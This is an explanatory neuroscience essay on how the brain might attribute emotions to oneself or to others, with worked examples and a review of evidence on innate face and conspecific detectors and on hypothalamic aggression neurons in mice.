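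Tickling is the more familiar example. In the best-known experiment, six volunteers lay in a scanner and either moved a piece of foam across their own left palm or felt an experimenter move it. Brain areas that process touch responded less when the volunteers moved the foam themselves. The cerebellum also responded less, but only when the movement produced a touch, which suggests that it was predicting the touch and not just registering the movement. However, in *The extraordinary enigma of ordinary tickle behavior*, Kilteni (2025) points out that light touch with soft foam probably produces an itch-like sensation, which people can largely produce in themselves. The tickling that makes people laugh requires firmer pressure and another person, and scientists still don't fully understand why people can't do it to themselves.

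It is less clear what the brain could copy when the signal is a feeling. One candidate is the command that the hypothalamus and brainstem send to the body when someone becomes angry, which speeds up the heart and raises blood pressure. The cortex could use a copy of this command to predict the body's state. If the cortex represented anger when no such command had gone out, the anger could not be what the listener himself was feeling at that moment. But the same would be true of anger he remembered from last week or expected to feel tomorrow, so the comparison could not distinguish Zoe's anger from either of these.

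The brain might instead copy the command to simulate. Whitford and Ford review evidence that silent inner speech reduces activity in the auditory cortex, as speaking aloud does, so some mental actions may also produce a corollary discharge. A similar signal could accompany simulated anger, though Byrnes's quick simulations are involuntary and may have no command behind them. The signal would also fail to separate self from other, because it would mark the anger as produced by the listener's own brain, which is true of every simulation, including one of Zoe.

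### Telling imagination from perception

People face a related problem when they imagine an object, because imagining uses some of the same brain areas as seeing. *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?* (Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea, 2026) considers why the brain doesn't avoid the problem with a separate system for imagination. Such a system would have to duplicate everything that the perceptual system has learned. Copying only the current image would take fewer resources, but the copy would be useless because, like a photograph of a video game, it couldn't show what will happen next. Reusing the perceptual system gives better predictions, but the brain then has to work out whether activity in that system reflects the world.

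Dijkstra and her colleagues discuss two cues that might help the brain tell imagined scenes from real ones. Imagined scenes usually contain less sensory detail, and people usually control them deliberately. Neither cue is reliable, because people sometimes need to imagine fine detail and some images come to mind involuntarily. People also use attention to deliberately control real perception.

Experiments suggest that the brain distinguishes imagination from perception partly by the strength of the signal. In *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination* (2023), Dijkstra and Fleming gave each participant only one critical trial, because people quickly learn that some stimuli are real. They concluded that imagined and perceived signals mix, and that people judge the result to be real if it is strong enough. In *A neural basis for distinguishing imagination from reality*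 (2025), Dijkstra's group found that activity in the fusiform gyrus, a visual area on the underside of the brain, predicted on individual trials whether people would confuse imagery with perception. This area interacted with a network in the frontal lobes that represented the yes-or-no judgement.

People don't seem to notice these mistakes. In *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality*, participants who imagined the stimulus they were trying to detect reported seeing it more often. They did not become more cautious about those reports, and in one of the two experiments they became more confident.

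Byrnes expects simulated feelings to be weak, so a threshold could help separate them from a person's own strong emotions. It would fail when the listener's own anger was slight, or when his vivid memory of a quarrel was as strong as present anger. It also could not distinguish a weak signal that came from Zoe's anger from one that came from his plan to confront her tomorrow.

### A switch between self and other

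The brain could use the same circuits for a person's own feelings and someone else's, with a separate control process determining whose state they represent. *Distinct effects of empathy on self–other processing* summarises Bird and Viding's self-to-other model of empathy as combining emotional contagion with a "self–other switch". *Self-other control* proposes a similar process for imitation, empathy and reasoning about other people's thoughts. In all three, information about one person can influence the representation of the other, as when people automatically imitate a companion's movements. People may need to distance themselves from the other person or engage with them more closely, depending on the situation.

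Training studies offer some support for a shared process. Santiesteban and colleagues taught people to inhibit their tendency to imitate, and they then did better at working out what someone else could see. De Guzman and colleagues trained people to control self and other in movement tasks, which increased both their motor system's empathic responses and the empathy they reported. If practice in one domain helps in another, the two probably share some mechanism, though it may be a general ability to suppress an unwanted response. However, Pronizius and colleagues found no such link between domains in the tasks they ran.

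A switch could explain why empathy seems both to blur the distinction between people and to sharpen it. Batson and colleagues found that people told to empathise with a fictional character felt more overlap between themselves and the character. But in an experiment by Mattan and colleagues, participants high in empathy were less distracted by what another person's avatar could see when their own avatar saw something different. Both results make sense if empathetic people are better at moving the switch, rather than just more likely to leave it set to "other".

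The main difficulty is explaining what sets the switch. When Zoe yells, some part of the brain must attribute the anger to her before the switch can move to "other", so the switch would only pass on that result. This could still be useful to the hypothalamus. If the switch's output always came from the same cells, perhaps in the temporoparietal junction (the cortex where the temporal and parietal lobes meet), the genome could connect those cells to the hypothalamus without having to identify Zoe. The switch would then do much the same job as Byrnes's flag, except that the cortex would control it.

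A simple switch also works badly when both people are angry. If the listener's anger circuits switch to representing Zoe's anger, they stop tracking his own, yet his reaction should depend on both. His brain would have to alternate quickly between the two or store one of them somewhere else.

### Separate neurons for each individual

If different neurons represented the listener's anger and Zoe's, the brain would not need a further tag to distinguish them. The connection through which a signal reached other cells would identify whose anger it was. The brain distinguishes light from sound this way, because the optic and auditory nerves lead to different places.

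The monkey neurons that fire only for a partner's actions fit this account, but the separation doesn't have to be complete. Fleming and Dijkstra (2026), in *A neuronal basis for mental imagery*, discuss recordings by Wadia and colleagues from the human ventral temporal cortex, an area that helps people recognise objects. About 40% of the neurons were active both when people saw an object and when they imagined it, and Fleming and Dijkstra think the true overlap is probably higher. Yet a computer program needed only a few neurons to tell seeing from imagining. Neurons for one's own anger and another person's might overlap as much and still preserve the difference. But the researchers trained the program on labelled examples, and it isn't clear that the brain uses the same information.

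Separate neurons for other people's feelings have the same drawback as a separate system for imagination. If the neurons for Zoe's anger don't share circuits with those for the listener's own, they can't use what those circuits have learned about how anger develops and what it makes people do. The listener's brain would have to learn this again by watching others.

The genome can't reserve neurons for Zoe, but it could reserve one population for the listener and another for everyone else, which would be enough to separate the listener's anger from Zoe's. But if the cortex learns from scratch, its neurons take on these roles through experience, and the hypothalamus would have to learn which inputs represent other people. This is harder because some neurons' responses change with the task, so a signal from the same cell doesn't always mean the same thing. The account also doesn't explain how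 a neuron comes to respond only to other people. It explains how the brain could keep track of whose anger it is representing once another process has identified the person.

### Inference from several cues

Oka and Isoda propose that the brain works out whose experience it is representing by estimating a probability. They adapted other researchers' model of how people decide whether a sight and a sound have the same cause. Later work applied that model to the feeling that a body part is one's own, which the rubber hand illusion can alter. In the illusion, an experimenter strokes a visible rubber hand and the participant's hidden hand at the same time, and the participant begins to feel that the rubber hand is theirs. Similarly, in monkeys, some cells in the parietal cortex start responding to the position of a realistic false arm after synchronous strokes, and they soon stop if the strokes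 fall out of time.

The model uses three cues. Appearance covers the shape, colour and texture of the body part. Contingency is whether what the person sees and feels follows from their movements as expected, so the comparison with a copied command becomes one source of evidence among several. Perspective is whether the body part appears from a first-person or a third-person viewpoint. The brain combines these cues with its prior expectation:

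P(self | cues) = P(self) × P(cues | self) ÷ [P(self) × P(cues | self) + P(other) × P(cues | other)]

Suppose someone watches a hand on a screen and at first thinks it is equally likely to be their own or someone else's. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| What the person observes | Probability if the hand is their own | Probability if it is someone else's |
|---|---|---|
| It looks like their hand | 0.8 | 0.4 |
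| It moves in time with their commands | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| They see it from a first-person angle | 0.9 | 0.3 |

If the cues are independent given whose hand it is, their probabilities can be multiplied. For "self" this gives 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.252, and for "other" 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.006. The probability that the hand is the person's own is 0.252 ÷ 0.258, or about 98%. If the picture instead lags behind the person's movements, and this lag has a probability of 0.05 for their own hand and 0.6 for someone else's, the products become 0.018 and 0.036. The probability then falls to 33%, even though the hand looks the same and appears from the same angle.

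Oka and Isoda also simulated the activity of 25 neurons, many of which followed a hidden belief that moved between "self" and "other". A statistical method recovered the belief from this activity. Since they had built the neurons to follow the belief, the result shows that the method could find such a signal in a real brain, but not that one exists. They acknowledge that the brain may use a different mechanism.

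The model concerns bodies, and its cues are less informative about feelings. An emotion has no shape or colour to compare with one's own. The nearest equivalent to contingency might be whether the anger that the cortex represents fits the state of the body. But the listener's heart may race because he is angry or because Zoe is frightening him. If his heart races with a probability of 0.8 when the anger is his and 0.6 when it is hers, a racing heart raises the probability that the anger is his only from 50% to 57%. The brain would have to rely mostly on other cues, such as the sight of her face.

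The model's choice between "self" and "other" is also a problem for anger. A hand belongs to one person, so the two options exclude each other, but the listener and Zoe can both be angry, as often happens with reciprocal anger. The brain would need to estimate each person's anger separately, or add a third possibility in which the anger belongs to both.

Oka and Isoda suggest that their model could help explain several disorders, including delusions of control in schizophrenia, in which patients attribute their own actions to someone else. They also suggest that people with autism may weigh the evidence atypically, in favour of "other". Because different weights can produce many different patterns of error, these explanations would be more convincing if researchers measured the weights first and then used them to predict the errors.

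### No simulation at all

Theory-theory avoids the attribution problem because the listener infers Zoe's anger from her voice, her face and what he knows about people, without activating his own anger circuits. *The role of empathy in shared intentionality* contrasts empathy as an internal re-creation of someone's emotion with empathy as a judgement about their thoughts and feelings.

This account easily explains reactions that don't match the other person's emotion. *Dissociating Empathy From Perspective-Taking* gives envy, compassion and pleasure at someone's misfortune as examples. A person can envy a colleague's happiness after simply working out that the colleague is happy. Byrnes's hypothesis also explains such reactions, so they don't count against simulation.

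Alvin Goldman cited the mistakes people make about others' minds as evidence for simulation. A chess player who simulates his opponent has to keep his own beliefs and goals out of the simulation, which Goldman called "quarantine". When quarantine fails, the player attributes his own knowledge or goals to his opponent. People do tend to make this kind of mistake. *The empathic brain and its dysfunction in psychiatric populations* describes a person's own perspective as the default for reasoning about others, one that people are usually unaware of using.

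A theory-theorist can reply that this is often sensible, because if the listener knows little about Zoe, his own likely reaction is reasonable evidence about hers. A better test would use a state unrelated to her. Suppose a parking ticket has made him angry and he then judges her neutral face to be angry. His anger is no evidence about her, so the mistake looks like a failure of quarantine. Quarantine is probably also harder for emotions than for chess. A player can set aside his plan to move a bishop, but the listener can't shut off the anger in his hypothalamus at will.

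Theory-theory has more trouble explaining brain activity during empathy. *Dissociating Empathy From Perspective-Taking* reports that researchers have found no single empathy network, and that the active regions depend on which emotion people share. Other people's pain, for example, activates the anterior insula and the anterior midcingulate cortex. There is no obvious reason why applying a general theory of how minds work would activate different regions for different emotions, although overlap between scans of people feeling pain and seeing others in pain doesn't prove that the same neurons are involved. Theory-theory also makes the hypothalamus's task as hard as possible, because the thought "Zoe is angry" would consist entirely of learned concepts, with no anger-related signal for the hypothalamus to respond to. Some other mechanism would have to turn that thought into a racing heart or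 a shout.

### How experiments could separate the accounts

Several of these accounts could be true at once. The brain could compare commands with their results, use the comparison as one cue in an inference, and let the inference set a switch. Each mechanism should still leave its own traces. The table applies the accounts to feelings, though most of the researchers who proposed them did not. Only the silencing predictions for the inference model come directly from Oka and Isoda, whose predictions were about recognising one's own body. The model's "hubs", where Oka and Isoda think the brain combines the cues, are the temporoparietal junction and the medial prefrontal cortex, which is on the inner surface of the frontal lobe.

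| Account | What recordings should show | What silencing a pathway should do | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with a copied command | A signal that follows commands to the body even when the body can't respond | Without the copy, one's own reactions seem to have an outside cause | Attributing one's own state to someone else |
| Switch | The same emotion neurons active for both people, with separate control activity that changes when attention moves between them | Without the switch, emotions remain but people confuse whose they are | Catching another person's emotion, or projecting one's own, especially just after a change of focus |
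| Separate neurons | Cells that respond to one person's emotion and not the other's, even when the task changes | Silencing one set removes responses to that person's emotions and spares the rest | Few confusions, except where the two sets of neurons overlap |
| Inference | Activity that rises and falls with the strength of the evidence | Silencing a hub causes errors across many situations, while silencing an area that handles one cue causes errors mainly when that cue matters | Mistakes when cues conflict or one has too much weight, as in the rubber hand illusion |
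| Theory without simulation | Activity that represents another person's anger without involving one's own anger circuits | Silencing one's own anger circuits leaves judgements about other people's anger intact | Mistakes that follow from false beliefs about people, with little effect of one's own unrelated mood |

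## Evidence for innate detectors of other animals and people

Byrnes's flag works only if something in the lower brain recognises other people before the cortex has learned what a person is. His argument that such detectors exist leaves open what they respond to, where they are, and whether they depend on the cortex. Newborns are a good place to start because they have had almost no time to learn.

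### Newborns and faces

In *Visual following and pattern discrimination of face-like stimuli by newborn infants* (1975), Goren, Sarty and Wu moved patterns in front of 40 babies whose median age was nine minutes. The babies turned their eyes and heads farther to follow a simple face than to follow scrambled versions of it or a blank. Psychologists largely ignored this result, perhaps partly because one-month-olds in other studies showed no preference for faces, and it was hard to see why an ability would be present at birth and missing a month later.

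Johnson, Dziurawiec and colleagues (1991) repeated the experiment in *Newborns' preferential tracking of face-like stimuli and its subsequent decline*. According to Morton and Johnson (1991), in *CONSPEC and CONLERN*, the team tested 24 babies at an average age of 37 minutes. The experimenter shuffled three head-sized white shapes: a face, a scrambled face and a blank. She saw only their identical backs, so she didn't know which one the baby was looking at as she moved it slowly sideways along a large protractor. On average, the babies' eyes followed the face for 48 degrees, the scrambled face for 40 and the blank for 21. The difference between the face and the scrambled face was statistically significant, but whether the shape had features mattered much more than how they were arranged.

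A second experiment, with 41 newborns at a different hospital, tested what about the face attracted them. The babies' eyes followed the face farther than its features in the wrong order or three dark squares arranged like an upside-down face. They did not follow it significantly farther than three squares positioned like eyes and a mouth. Morton and Johnson concluded that the simplest innate specification would be three dark blobs in the right arrangement. The support for this is weak, because the babies didn't follow the upright squares significantly farther than the upside-down ones either.

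The researchers also found an explanation for the one-month-olds' results. When babies in a slowly rotating chair had to turn to keep a picture in view, five-week-olds turned farther for a face, but 10- and 19-week-olds did not. When babies looked at one picture at a time, the five-week-olds had no preference and the 10-week-olds preferred the face. Morton and Johnson therefore proposed two mechanisms. CONSPEC contains rough innate information about faces and makes newborns turn towards them, probably using subcortical structures such as the superior colliculus. CONLERN, which depends mainly on the cortex, learns from the faces the baby then sees. They considered whether CONSPEC also controls when CONLERN learns, which would make it much like the training signal for Byrnes's predictor, but they preferred the simpler idea that it only directs the baby's attention.

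The decline in face tracking is a potential problem for Byrnes's theory. Morton and Johnson suggest that the cortex begins to inhibit the subcortical pathway in the second or third month. If this inhibition silenced the detector completely, the predictor for the conspecific flag would lose its visual training signal and might gradually unlearn its response to people. But the detector could keep working after it stops controlling where the baby looks, and voices and touch could still provide a training signal.

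Babies might also learn about faces very quickly. Rosa Salva, Farroni and colleagues (2011), in *The Evolution of Social Orienting*, call this one of the most common criticisms of such research, because most of the newborns studied have already had several hours of visual experience. Morton and Johnson's data count against it. If babies were learning the preference, it should have been stronger in older newborns, but it was slightly, though not significantly, weaker in the older babies in the group of 41, and significantly weaker in those in another group on their second day of life.

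Another possibility is that newborns look at faces only because of their contrast. Newborns see only coarse detail, and according to one model they look at whatever has the most contrast at the scale they see best. Kleiner tested this in 1987 by separating images of a face and a lattice into two components, the amount of contrast at each scale and its position, and recombining them. As the model predicted, newborns generally preferred images with the face's amounts of contrast. But when two images both had those amounts, the babies spent 69% of the time looking at the one in which the contrast formed a face. Morton and Johnson take this as evidence for CONSPEC, although Kleiner did not.

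Not every later study found a preference for faces. Easterbrook, Kisilevsky and colleagues (1999), in *Faceness or complexity*, reported that newborns less than two days old followed patterned stimuli farther than a blank. The newborns followed the patterns about equally far, except for features arranged in a line, which they followed less far. The researchers favoured the contrast model. *Newborns' preference for faces* (2002) counts their study as an exception in a literature that mostly supports the original finding, but offers a different explanation for the preference. In its experiments, newborns preferred patterns with more elements in the upper half, and chose a pattern that didn't resemble a face over one that did when the non-face pattern was higher up.

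A preference for top-heavy patterns might be enough for the detector Byrnes needs, since a newborn probably sees few such patterns at close range other than faces. A general preference for contrast would not work, because Morton and Johnson report that newborns turned much farther for a checkerboard designed to suit their vision than for the standard face. A detector based on contrast would therefore respond more strongly to a checkerboard than to a mother's face. Tracking also shows only that babies turn towards faces, and their brainstems might direct their eyes without signalling that another person is present.

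### A pathway for fish-like motion

Researchers can follow a detector's signals much further in zebrafish. Zebrafish begin to swim in groups at about two weeks old, and a projected black dot attracts them if it moves in short bursts, as fish do. In *Visual recognition of social signals by a tectothalamic neural circuit*, Kappel, Förster and colleagues (2022) imaged 28,306 responsive neurons in 11 fish as dots moved nearby, in bursts or smoothly. About 13% of the neurons responded at least three times as strongly to the bursts. These neurons were most concentrated in the dorsal thalamus, a relay area deep in the brain, where they responded best to about 1.2 bursts per second, close to the fish's own rate of 1.25.

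The thalamic neurons barely responded when the whole scene moved in bursts, as it does when the fish itself swims. They therefore distinguish a neighbour's movement from the visual effects of the fish's own movement, apparently without needing a copy of the swimming command. Kappel and colleagues also found these neurons in week-old larvae, which don't yet swim in groups, and in larvae raised in isolation. The neurons' response to fish-like motion thus depends little on social experience, as Byrnes's hypothesis requires.

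The researchers then traced 34 cells from the same part of the thalamus in electron microscope images of a larva's brain. The cells received input from the optic tectum, the fish counterpart of the superior colliculus. Eight sent axons to the front of the hypothalamus, five to its middle and one to the neighbouring preoptic region. Others sent axons elsewhere, including to the brainstem. The researchers chose these cells by location and had not recorded their activity, so some may not respond to fish-like motion.

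Destroying neurons in the tectum made the fish much less attracted to the moving dots and disrupted the way the fish grouped with real fish. It also cut the number of burst-preferring neurons found in the thalamus from about 94 per fish to four. Damaging the relevant part of the thalamus with a laser also reduced attraction. After either kind of damage, the fish still kept their distance from dots at close range and fled from looming shapes.

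This is the best evidence in this section for an innate detector that sends signals to the hypothalamus. It is less clear that those signals act as a general flag. The pathway affects approach but not close-range avoidance, although a fish may not need to recognise what it is avoiding to avoid a collision. The pathway also detects only one cue, motion. *Perceptual mechanisms of social affiliation in zebrafish* reports that a fish's shape alone can also attract zebrafish, so a single flag would have to combine shape with motion. One hint that the thalamus combines different senses is that the burst-preferring cells overlap with an area that expresses a gene called *pth2*, whose activity reflects the number of nearby fish, detected through mechanical signals rather than sight.

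### Faces in the monkey superior colliculus

In primates, the superior colliculus is the leading candidate for an innate face detector. In *Neuronal responses to face-like and facial stimuli in the monkey superior colliculus*, Nguyen, Matsumoto and colleagues (2014) reported recording from 605 of its neurons, 216 of which responded to images. The responses were fastest for face-like patterns of three dark blobs on a bright oval, and blurring the images made no difference. The researchers regarded the colliculus as part of a rapid route that bypasses the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes. In *A Prototypical Template for Rapid Face Detection Is Embedded in the Monkey Superior Colliculus*, Le, Le and colleagues (2020) hypothesised that the colliculus contains an innate system for detecting faces.

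Yu, Katz and colleagues (2023), in *Short-latency preference for faces in the primate superior colliculus*, tested the route directly by showing two adult macaques 150 images of faces, bodies, hands, fruit and vegetables, and human-made objects, matched for contrast, size and level of detail. About half of the 222 neurons recorded in the colliculus distinguished between the categories within 60 milliseconds, and almost all of those responded most strongly to faces. Face-selective areas of the cortex usually take 80 to 100 milliseconds. A computer program using the activity of the colliculus neurons could distinguish faces from other images with 80% accuracy by 60 milliseconds. It could also distinguish monkey faces from human ones with 69% accuracy early in the response and 89% later.

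The researchers then temporarily inactivated part of the lateral geniculate nucleus, the main relay from the eyes to the visual cortex. The colliculus also gets input directly from the eyes, so a detector that relied on that input should have kept working. But in the 114 neurons they recorded before and during the inactivation, almost all visual responses disappeared, and no preference for faces remained. The relay has no known connections to the colliculus in primates, so the signals most likely reach it through the primary visual cortex. The final version of the study appeared in 2024.

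These findings weaken the claim that adults have a face detector independent of the cortex. If the cortex learns from scratch, as Byrnes assumes, the genome could wire a cortex-dependent detector to recognise faces only if the cortex's signals took a predictable form.

The colliculus may be able to rely on signals from the primary visual cortex, because they represent simple features, such as edges at particular places and angles, rather than learned concepts such as "Zoe". Yu and colleagues built a model from such features that separated faces from other images with about 80% accuracy. This shows that the information is available to the colliculus at this early stage. It doesn't show that the genome specifies how to use it, because the model learned how to combine the features from labelled images.

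Byrnes could also reply that newborns use a different route. *Fast Detector/First Responder* argues that subcortical structures very probably control newborns' visually guided behaviour, because the cortex is immature and has limited activity. A direct pathway from the eyes could detect faces at birth and then lose influence as the cortex matures, which would fit Morton and Johnson's finding that face tracking declines in the second month. Yu and colleagues studied only adults, so their experiment doesn't test this. Testing it would mean inactivating the same relay in newborn monkeys and seeing whether the face responses persisted.

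The experiment also can't show what the cortex contributes. Inactivating the relay removed responses to every kind of image, so the cortical signals may carry the information about faces, or the colliculus may detect faces itself but need input from the cortex to respond at all. Byrnes's proposal could still be right if the information comes from the cortex, since he allows that the innate visual detectors may be in a neighbouring nucleus instead.

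Even if the detector depends on the cortex, it could help the cortex learn. Richard Krauzlis, who led the work, suggests in the National Eye Institute's *NIH researchers discover new face-detecting brain circuit* that this early preference may drive the development of more advanced face recognition. Morton and Johnson gave CONSPEC a similar role.

The colliculus may also respond to how another animal seems to feel. *Neuronal processing of facial expressions in the primate superior colliculus* (Yu, Katz and Krauzlis, 2026) identifies two largely separate groups of neurons that respond to facial expressions. One responds more strongly to threatening faces early on, and the other responds more strongly to fearful faces later. If people have similar neurons, Zoe's angry face could make the listener react without his brain simulating her anger. If those neurons responded only to other people's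 faces, his brain wouldn't need a further tag to tell their signals from his own anger. But they could not explain why he reacts when he merely thinks about how angry she is.

### Mouse neurons that track company

Byrnes's best guess for the flag's location is the medial preoptic area of the hypothalamus, where many cell groups are involved in social behaviour. In *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025) found cells in this area that track whether a mouse has company. They separated adult female siblings for up to five days and then reunited them. The longer a mouse had been alone, the more time it spent with its sibling afterwards.

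One group of neurons was active while the mouse was alone and quickly fell silent when its sibling returned. Another group was silent during isolation and became active at the reunion. These "reunion neurons" look like good candidates for the flag because they are in the right area and turn on when another mouse appears.

But their response was too specific for a detector of conspecifics, which should also respond to a stranger female, a pup or a castrated male. None of these affected them in the same way as a sibling's return. Soft cloth, however, could partly substitute for a sibling. When isolated mice ran through a cloth-lined tunnel, the touch inhibited more than 90% of the isolation neurons and activated about 35% of the reunion neurons. A crude detector might well respond to cloth, but it should not respond to cloth more readily than to an actual mouse.

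Activation experiments suggest that the isolation neurons represent a need for company and the reunion neurons represent its satisfaction. When Liu and colleagues activated the isolation neurons, mice that already had company sought more contact, and they avoided the place where the stimulation happened. Activating the reunion neurons made isolated mice less eager for contact, and the mice preferred the place where it happened. The two groups work much like neurons for hunger and fullness. About 80% of the reunion neurons are inhibitory, and some connect directly to the isolation neurons, so company could reduce the need for company the way food reduces hunger.

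Touch seems to matter more for this need than knowing that others are there. Mice that spent three days behind a perforated divider could hear and smell their siblings, but they sought as much contact afterwards as mice that had been alone. Byrnes's flag should have been on for much of that time, because it responds to sounds and smells as well as touch. The neurons also seem too slow to be the flag, which has to change within a fraction of a second. After the sibling left, the combined activity of the two groups took minutes to return to its earlier state. A flag elsewhere could still provide some of the input to these neurons.

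### Present and absent companions

None of these studies reports a group of neurons that responds both to a conspecific that is present and to the thought of one that is absent, which is the most distinctive property of Byrnes's flag. Without this property, the lower brain could recognise Zoe as a person when she yells, but could not identify the anger as someone else's when the listener is at home remembering the argument. The reunion neurons were silent in isolated mice, which is also slight evidence that they are not the flag, because the flag should have been active whenever those mice thought about their absent siblings. But it is hard to tell when a mouse is thinking about its siblings, or whether it ever does.

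In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes proposes a search that would begin by tracing where the cells of a known detector send their axons. Kappel and colleagues have in effect taken this step in zebrafish, where the candidates now include parts of the hypothalamus and the preoptic region.

Tracing alone would probably produce too many candidates. For example, some cells that receive face signals from the superior colliculus may only help turn the eyes towards the face. Researchers could narrow the list by tracing a second detector that uses another sense, such as one for voices, and looking for cells that receive signals from both detectors. They could then record from those cells to test whether they respond to strangers as well as companions, but not to objects that are equally rewarding or frightening.

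To test the response to absent companions, researchers could teach an animal that one tone means a companion is about to arrive and another means food. Byrnes's model predicts that after enough training, the companion tone will activate the flag before the companion arrives, while the food tone will not. Researchers would also need separate tones for strangers and for companions the animal dislikes, because otherwise the cells might be responding to the prospect of pleasant company. A positive result would show that the cells respond when the animal expects a companion, but they may not respond whenever it thinks of one.

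## Hypothalamic neurons active in both fighting and watching fights

If the brain needs to mark activity in any of its cells as someone else's anger, it should be in the cells that drive an animal's own attacks. In male mice, many of these are in the ventrolateral part of the ventromedial hypothalamus, or VMHvl. In *Functional identification of an aggression locus in the mouse hypothalamus*, Lin, Boyle and colleagues stimulated neurons there with light, which made males attack females and even inanimate objects.

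In 2023, Taehong Yang, Nirao Shah and others at Stanford reported that some VMHvl neurons are active both when a male mouse fights and when he watches other mice fight. The Stanford news article *Scientists discover mirror neurons in mice and find they're tuned to aggression* (Bai, 2023) describes this as the first discovery of mirror neurons in mice and the first in the hypothalamus.

### Watching through a divider

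The Stanford researchers started fights by putting a male mouse into another male's cage. The resident would attack the intruder and rattle its tail as a threat, while a third male watched through a transparent divider. The researchers first used fibre photometry, in which an optical fibre picks up the combined calcium signal of many neurons. They measured only VMHvl neurons that have a receptor for the hormone progesterone. They did this in 14 males, according to *JC* (Mimica, 2023), a critique on the neuroscientist Bartul Mimica's blog. The signal rose when a mouse attacked or rattled its tail, and rose less when it watched another mouse do so.

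The watchers' neurons responded only while the watcher was facing the fight, and they stopped when the researchers turned off the lights. They did not respond when the watcher saw other mice sniffing, grooming or running on a wheel. In a fighting mouse, the smell of the other male's pheromones triggers the neurons. The same neurons therefore receive different information in the two situations, even if they respond alike.

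The neurons also responded to the sight of fighting in mice that had never fought or seen a fight before. This doesn't fit easily with Byrnes's model, in which a circuit first learns from one's own anger and then recognises anger in others. A mouse that had never fought should have had little chance to learn this, unless something else had put it in a similar state. The response looks more like a built-in reaction.

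Photometry can't show whether the same neurons are active during both fighting and watching. Nair and colleagues (2023) point out in *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state* that averaging the signal hides what individual cells do. If half the neurons responded only to fighting and the other half only to watching, the combined signal would still rise both times. The Stanford team therefore also filmed individual neurons through a miniature microscope. Bai reports that nearly the same set was active in fighters and watchers. Watching excited some neurons and inhibited others.

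To find out what these neurons do, the researchers permanently labelled the VMHvl neurons that were active while the mice watched a fight, and later silenced or activated them. Silencing them cut attacks and tail-rattles against a male intruder to about a third of the normal number. Activating them tripled the number of attacks. It also made the mice attack females, which they would normally have tried to mate with, and rattle their tails at their own reflections.

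So neurons that are active while a mouse watches a fight also help cause its own attacks. This is stronger evidence than the monkey recordings that first revealed mirror neurons, which showed only when cells were active. But the experiment tested the neurons' role when the mouse itself meets an intruder, and Bai notes that the researchers did not investigate how watching affected the watchers. The mice may not need these neurons to recognise a fight, and the activity may have no effect on a mouse that is only watching. The labelling could also have included neurons that were active during the chosen period for other reasons.

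### Doubts about the measurements

Mimica accepts that the data are interesting but thinks they need stricter analysis. The response to watching was large on some trials and almost absent on others. One representative male contributed only seven trials for attacks and nine for tail-rattling, so one or two extreme trials could have shifted its average. Mimica suggests checking whether the result holds in each half of the data and shuffling the data to see how often it would appear by chance.

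He also questions why the researchers compared a baseline from ten to five seconds before an attack with a value near the peak of the ten seconds after it began. Any fluctuating signal has peaks, so comparing a peak with an average would tend to show an increase even if nothing had happened. However, if the researchers measured responses to grooming and wheel-running in the same way, the lack of an increase there suggests that the method alone didn't produce the result.

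The watchers' own aggressive movements might also explain the activity. On average, watchers rattled their tails much less than the fighters, and about as often as mutant males that can't sense certain pheromones and don't normally fight. Mimica argues that even a few small movements could have produced the activity if they coincided with the attacks on the other side of the divider. The Stanford researchers reported that the activity coincided with the fighters' behaviour and not with the watchers' occasional tail-rattles, but did not publish the supporting data.

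The two recording methods also gave different results for the size of the response. Watching produced a weaker signal than fighting in the photometry, but the peak activity of individual neurons was about the same in both. The researchers attribute this to photometry also detecting signals from the neurons' branches, while the microscope records only the cell bodies. If watching activated the neurons more weakly, the strength of the signal could help tag the aggression as another mouse's, much as weak signals help people recognise that they are imagining something.

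### A slow state in both conditions

A second laboratory, at the California Institute of Technology, found similar activity using a different analysis. Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*, filmed individual VMHvl neurons in the same male mice as they fought and as they watched fights. The researchers looked for patterns across the whole group of neurons rather than asking what each one responded to.

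The researchers were looking for a line attractor, a pattern of activity that can settle at many levels and stay there for a while. It behaves like a ball in a long, level trough. If pushed along the trough, the ball stays in its new place, but if pushed up the side, it rolls back to the bottom. If the ball's position along the trough represents how aggressive the animal is, each provocation can move it further, and it will stay there after the provocation ends. In the brain, the activity gradually falls back, as if the trough sloped slightly.

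The analysis summarises the activity of all the recorded neurons with two numbers, which change over time. In a simplified version, each number follows a rule:

next value = λ × present value + new input

Here λ determines how much of the present value remains at the next measurement. The activity fades to about 37% of its starting value in 1 ÷ |ln λ| measurements, a period called its time constant. At ten measurements a second, for example, a λ of 0.9 gives a time constant of just under one second, and a λ of 0.998 gives one of about 50 seconds. In Vinograd and colleagues' mice, the slow number had a time constant of roughly 50 to 200 seconds. The other number changed faster and followed the intruder's arrival.

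The slow number rose and stayed high both when a mouse attacked and when it watched an attack. About 70% of the neurons that contributed to it were the same in both conditions. The researchers trained a simple program to detect attacks from the slow number, using only data from when a mouse was watching. The program also detected attacks when that mouse was fighting.

To test whether the VMHvl sustains this state itself, Vinograd and colleagues held mice's heads still under a microscope and had them watch a fight. They then removed the other animals and stimulated five of the slow neurons with light for two seconds every 20 seconds. Activity across the slow group built up with each of the first three pulses. The build-up couldn't have come from watching a fight, because the other mice were gone. When the researchers stimulated five of the fast neurons instead, the activity faded after every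 pulse. In the eight mice tested, the strength of the connections among the slow neurons accounted for 87% of the variation in how slowly the state faded.

Stimulating the slow neurons had no obvious effect on the mice's behaviour. But the mice couldn't have fought with their heads held still, so this shows little about whether a gate normally stops the activity from causing an attack. The Stanford watchers couldn't reach the fighters either, but they could have threatened them by rattling their tails, and mostly didn't. This is slight evidence for a gate, unless watching activated the neurons too weakly to produce a threat.

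### Where a tag could be

If attacking and watching another mouse attack produce similar activity in a mouse's VMHvl, its brain must have some other way to tell them apart. Other neurons, in the VMHvl or elsewhere, could signal the difference. The shared neurons could also fire differently in the two cases, or the areas that receive their signals could combine those signals with information about the situation.

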